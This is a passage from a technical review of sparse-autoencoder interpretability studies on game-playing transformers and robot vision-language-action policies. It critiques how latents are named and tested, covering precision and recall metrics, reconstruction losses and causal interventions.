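No shape has the same bucket under both rules, so one sensible move is enough to identify the rule. If the agent sends a circle to bucket 0, success means rule 1 applies and failure means rule 2 does. The best possible agent is wrong half the time on its first move and makes no errors after that, so it averages 0.5 errors over nine objects.

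The agent is a transformer with six layers, eight heads and a width of 256. Its input contains up to eight earlier rounds, each with the board, the action and the feedback, followed by the current board. An object takes five tokens (two coordinates, shape, colour and size), so a full board with its start and end markers takes 47. An attempt takes seven tokens. To choose an action, the model picks a column, then a row, then a bucket, and a special token before each choice is its decision position. Tan and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate successful moves from a script, then used reinforcement learning for 10,000 episodes.

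They then froze the agent, recorded its activations at the three decision tokens and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. In a full round only three tokens in 54 are decision tokens, so an autoencoder trained on every token would have been trained mostly on board descriptions. One of the latents they describe is numbered 8720, which implies that the dictionary has at least 34 times as many latents as the activation vectors have dimensions.

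To name latents, Tan and colleagues used the agent's own choices. There are eight labels, one for each shape and each bucket. A latent's precision for a label is the share of its firings on which the label is true. For a required precision $\tau$, they select all the latents that reach it and compute recall, the share of decisions with that label on which at least one of them fires. They repeat this for thresholds from 0.30 to 0.98 and take the area under the resulting curve, scaled so that 1 is perfect. On 10,000 held-out activations the results were:

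| Labels | Normalised area | Recall at threshold 0.8 | Group precision at threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.912 | 0.892 | 0.617 |

Group precision is the precision of the selected latents taken as one detector, which fires whenever any of them does. It can fall well below 0.8 even when every latent reaches 0.8. For example, four latents might all fire on the same 80 decisions for bucket 0, and each might also fire on 20 wrong decisions that none of the others fire on. Each latent then has a precision of 80/100, or 0.8, but together they fire on 80 right decisions and 80 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.5.

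The perfect recall for buckets is therefore less impressive than it looks. If the agent uses the four buckets equally often, a group with full recall and a precision of 0.513 fires on about half of all decisions, including nearly a third of those for other buckets. The definition of precision also sets no minimum number of firings, so a latent that fires once in the sample has a precision of 1 for whichever bucket the agent chose that time. A dictionary with thousands of such latents could reach high recall even if none of them were meaningful.

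Single latents give evidence that is easier to interpret. One fires at the start of episodes when the agent sends a circle to bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time, as expected for a first guess. Another fires when the agent sends a square to bucket 2, a move that is correct under rule 1 and consistently succeeds when this latent is active. In an episode under rule 1, the agent tries a triangle in bucket 2, fails, and then puts a triangle in bucket 3. The latents for "triangle" and "bucket 2" are active on the first move, and those for "triangle" and "bucket 3" on the second.

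### How much the autoencoder had to discover

Tan and colleagues did not train the autoencoder on reconstruction alone. With $h$ for an activation, $z$ for its latents, $\hat h$ for the reconstruction and $\ell$ for the agent's action logits, the loss is

$$\|\hat h - h\|^2 + \beta \|z\|_1 + 0.1\,\|G(z) - \ell\|^2$$

where $G$ is an extra linear map that predicts the logits from the latents. To see what the last term does, suppose that the agent's own output map is linear, with weights $W$. One thing $G$ can do is apply the same map to the reconstruction, and the term then becomes $0.1\,\|W(\hat h - h)\|^2$. If $W$ stretches some direction by a factor of $s$, an error of length $\epsilon$ along it costs

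$$(1 + 0.1\,s^2)\,\epsilon^2$$

For $s = 10$, that is 11 times the penalty for an equal error in a direction that does not affect the action. The extra term therefore weights action information as if it were larger, just as state vectors counted for more than returns in the earlier example.

The activation at the last decision token has to determine the bucket, and the extra loss term rewards latents from which a linear map can predict the bucket. Finding bucket latents therefore reveals little about how the agent represents the game. The shape result is more informative, because the agent outputs coordinates and never a shape. A second dictionary trained without the extra term would show how much each result depends on it, but Tan and colleagues do not report one.

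They also don't score the most interesting label, the hidden rule itself. An agent that has inferred rule 1 might have a latent that stays active for all four shapes after the first feedback, or it might have no such latent and work out each bucket separately from the history. Shape and bucket labels can't show which is true.

They also did not change any latent and watch the agent's next move. The obvious edit is to switch off "bucket 3" and switch on "bucket 2" at the last decision token. If the activation comes from the final layer, this would be a weak test because it would do little more than edit the output. A stronger test would use two matched runs that differ in one piece of feedback and, because an accepted object disappears, in the next board. Copying only the latents for an inferred rule from one run to the other, at an early layer, should then change the buckets the agent chooses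 for all four shapes.

Feedback records what the environment did, whereas the user chooses the return-to-go. Because the user chooses it, the return would be a convenient label for naming latents. MemoryDT's eight cases would keep the return separate from the action because, leaving aside one exceptional case, the model turns right in half the cases at each return. A latent for "low return" would therefore have a precision of only 0.5 for "turn right" and could not be confused with a latent for that action.

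### Othello, where every token is a move

Zhang's (2026) master's thesis at UCLA, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, avoids most of these complications. The transformer has six layers and a width of 128, and was trained on about 5.7 million random games of Othello on a six-by-six board. Each token is a move, written as the number of a square, and the model predicts the next move at every position. Input and output share a natural vocabulary, as in text, and the sequences contain no states or rewards.

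Several moves are usually legal, so Zhang measures top-$k$ accuracy. When $k$ moves are legal, this is the share of the model's $k$ highest-ranked moves that are legal. The model scores 99.62%.

Zhang trained two kinds of dictionary for each layer. One is a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream. The other is a transcoder, which takes an MLP's input and reproduces the MLP's output through a sparse dictionary, so that its latents describe what the MLP computes. Both have 8,192 latents. Neither training loss contains a reconstruction error. The dictionary's output replaces the original activation in the frozen transformer, and training minimises

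$$L_{CE} + \lambda L_0$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the transformer's ordinary error in predicting the next move and $L_0$ the number of active latents. With any one dictionary in place, the model keeps a top-k accuracy of 99.3 to 99.6%.

This end-to-end training would solve the scaling problem in a Decision Transformer. If the turn at the wall depends on the return, losing the return produces the wrong action and a large loss, even if its vector is short. Losing details that don't affect any action would not add to the loss. This training takes a lot of compute for large models, but MemoryDT is small enough for it to be practical.

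Without a reconstruction term, nothing forces the dictionary's output to resemble the vector it replaces. The dictionary could therefore lead to the same predictions through a somewhat different computation, and its latents would then partly describe that computation. Zhang overlooks this possibility in arguing that, because accuracy is almost unchanged, any latent that resists explanation must reflect the transformer's own representations and not a fault in training. Measuring the reconstruction error after training would show whether the computation had changed.

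To name the latents, Zhang wrote roughly 700 yes-or-no descriptions of the board and the game's history, such as "an opponent's piece is on square 8", and fitted a decision tree to each latent to predict from these descriptions when the latent fires. Each tree's accuracy was measured by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. In the first layer, 58.1% of transcoder latents and 35.8% of autoencoder latents had trees with an F1 above 0.99. In the last layer, the figures were 1.8% and 6.8%.

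These scores come from samples with equal numbers of positions where the latent fires and where it doesn't, which can inflate the scores for rare latents. Suppose a latent fires in 1% of positions, and its tree identifies all of them but also wrongly predicts firing in 1% of the rest. The tree's precision would be 0.99 in a balanced sample but only about 0.5 in ordinary games.

Zhang also tried random forests, more powerful classifiers that combine 100 trees each, but they helped surprisingly little. For 13% of transcoder latents and 20% of autoencoder latents, neither the tree nor the forest reached an F1 of 0.9. The list of names probably had no suitable description for these latents, and without text to read, a researcher can find only names that are already on it.

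The causal tests are the strongest part of the thesis. In one, the current move was square 32, and Zhang swapped the activations of two first-layer transcoder latents, "the move is 32" and "the move is 18". The model's predictions then changed as if the move had been 18. The probability of moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

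Changing the model's representation of the board was harder. Zhang switched off nine latents in the fifth layer that represented an opponent's piece on square 8. The probability of a move that the piece had made illegal rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, while switching off an unrelated latent had no effect. But the probability of the moves that were legal only because of the piece fell only from 25.68% to 21.84%, so much of the model's information about the piece remained after the edit. The same edit one or two layers earlier had almost no effect.

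Autoencoder latents also had causal effects. Removing the latent for "square 16 has not been played" cut the probability of playing 16 by more than 90% at all 14 steps where that move was legal. However, all six of Zhang's experiments use a single 32-move game, so they show that these latents matter in that game but not how often a latent with a good name has the effect its name suggests.

### Naming latents by what a robot does

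In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) took their labels from the robot's movements. A robot's actions are streams of numbers, and it is hard to list 700 descriptions of a kitchen. They studied two vision-language-action policies, OpenVLA and π0.5. OpenVLA represents each action as seven tokens with 256 bins each, much as the Trajectory Transformer does. π0.5 has a vision-language backbone and a separate network, the action expert, that produces several continuous actions at once.

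The simulated tasks come in four suites, and Jin and colleagues trained one dictionary for each network, suite and layer they examined. They then found physical events without using the dictionaries:

1. They reduced the path of the robot's gripper to the fewest points that straight lines could connect without straying too far from the original path. These points tend to mark moments such as a grasp or a release.
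2. Within each task, they grouped the points by camera image, robot state and progress through the episode, and kept groups that occurred in at least half the episodes.
3. They scored every latent by whether its activation spiked, rose or fell within five steps of such an event.

For OpenVLA, a vision-language model generated short descriptions of the events, but these were not used to compute the scores. This method cannot detect events that do not affect the gripper's path, such as an object slipping.

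Before testing any latent, Jin and colleagues checked whether the robots still worked when a dictionary's reconstruction replaced the original activations. π0.5 succeeded in over 95% of attempts at every layer tested. OpenVLA normally succeeded in 68.0% of attempts, but it succeeded in none when the replacement was at layer 16, even though the dictionary there explained 99.9% of the variance. With the replacement at the last layer, it succeeded in 34.8%.

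Jin and colleagues blame small errors that push an action into the wrong bin and build up as the robot moves. Another possible cause is a few vectors that are much longer than the rest. These could produce a nearly perfect score while the dictionary lost the information needed for actions, and they could also explain why only 3.1% of the latents at layer 16 ever fired. Ahmed and colleagues found such vectors at a nearby layer of OpenVLA, but it isn't clear whether Jin and colleagues' data contained any. Reporting the dictionary's error separately for each token type would show whether these vectors were the cause.

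To test a latent, they subtracted only its own contribution and left the rest of the activation alone:

$$h' = h - z_i\, d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the latent's activation and $d_i$ its direction. Whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct stays in $h$, so the poor reconstructions for OpenVLA don't affect this test. They compared the latents with the highest event scores with those most active near events, those most active over the whole task, and a random choice. The figures are average success rates with one latent removed:

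| Network and layer | No edit | Event score | Active near events | Active over the task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, the event scores clearly identified latents that matter. In the action expert, removing almost any strongly active latent stopped the robot from working, so the event labels didn't help identify which ones matter.

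Further controls weaken the evidence linking a latent to its event. In OpenVLA, removing latents chosen for one task lowered success by 17.8 percentage points on that task and by 17.3 on a different one. A weaker edit to the action expert lowered success by 24.0 and 26.9 points, respectively. If the latents represented one task's grasp, removing them should have harmed that task more than others. Jin and colleagues suggest that the latents serve movements common to many tasks, such as reaching and grasping.

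They also tested whether the dictionary was needed by making changes of the same size along other directions. In the action expert, partly suppressing a selected latent reduced success from 99.0% to 77.0%, compared with 79.5% for a principal component and 89.0% for a random direction. In OpenVLA, none of these milder edits had a measurable effect. When they retrained a dictionary from a different random start, at most two of the five highest-ranked latents had a counterpart in the new one.

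Success rates don't capture changes in how a robot moves. Multiplying one action-expert latent from the random sample by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and it still succeeded in all 30 attempts. A latent from the ranked group produced a 7.2 cm increase on another task. Jin and colleagues later gave the robot an unrelated instruction and amplified a latent that had raised the bowl slightly under the normal instruction. The bowl rose no higher than without the edit, so the latent could only adjust a lift that was already happening.

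### Names that have to survive new episodes

Rogers and colleagues label latents by how an episode ends, the closest any of these studies comes to using a return. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten long tasks and looked for latents whose strongest activations coincided with success or failure. For one latent, 29 of the 30 episodes with the strongest activation failed. They then had a vision-language model describe what the robot was doing when such a latent became active, and tested whether the description predicted the activation in new video clips. The descriptions scored 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 for descriptions assigned to the wrong latents.

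Task difficulty could explain some of the link to failure. OpenVLA succeeded in only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a latent that activates only in response to moka pots would correlate with failure. This explanation is less likely for the latent in question, which was strongly active in failures on four different tasks. Rogers and colleagues did not intervene on the latents to test whether any of them causes failure.

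Ahmed and colleagues have the strictest rule for naming latents. They fix a list of concepts in advance, such as "the gripper is about to close". They name a latent after a concept if the latent fires at least 50 times and the concept is true on at least 90% of those firings. The name must then pass again on new episodes, with firings from at least five episodes and no more than half of the firings from any one. This excludes latents that fire once and match a label by luck, which the Game of Hidden Rules scores do not rule out.

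The naming rule may affect what researchers conclude about these policies. Ahmed and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a frame and named latents by inspecting episodes. Swann and colleagues classed at most a tenth of the latents as general and most of the rest as memories of particular scenes. Ahmed and colleagues kept the tokens separate and used fixed tests to name latents. Many of the names held in new situations, and for OpenVLA they held even on a task absent from the dictionary's training data. No neurons or random directions in OpenVLA received names. Both the tokens and the naming rule differed between the studies, so it is unclear which mattered more.

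The last test was to hold a named latent at 1.5 times its highest recorded activation while the robot ran. In OpenVLA, for 12 of 14 directions of movement, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Random vectors of the same size raised it by no more than 0.08.

With π0.5, intervening on a latent moved the arm along the correct axis but in the wrong direction. A latent that had fired reliably before movements to one side reduced the share of those movements from 0.36 to 0.06. Directions that Ahmed and colleagues had fitted directly to the labels also had reversed effects, so the dictionary did not cause the reversal. A latent can fire before the arm moves one way and still push it the other way, and only an intervention can reveal this.
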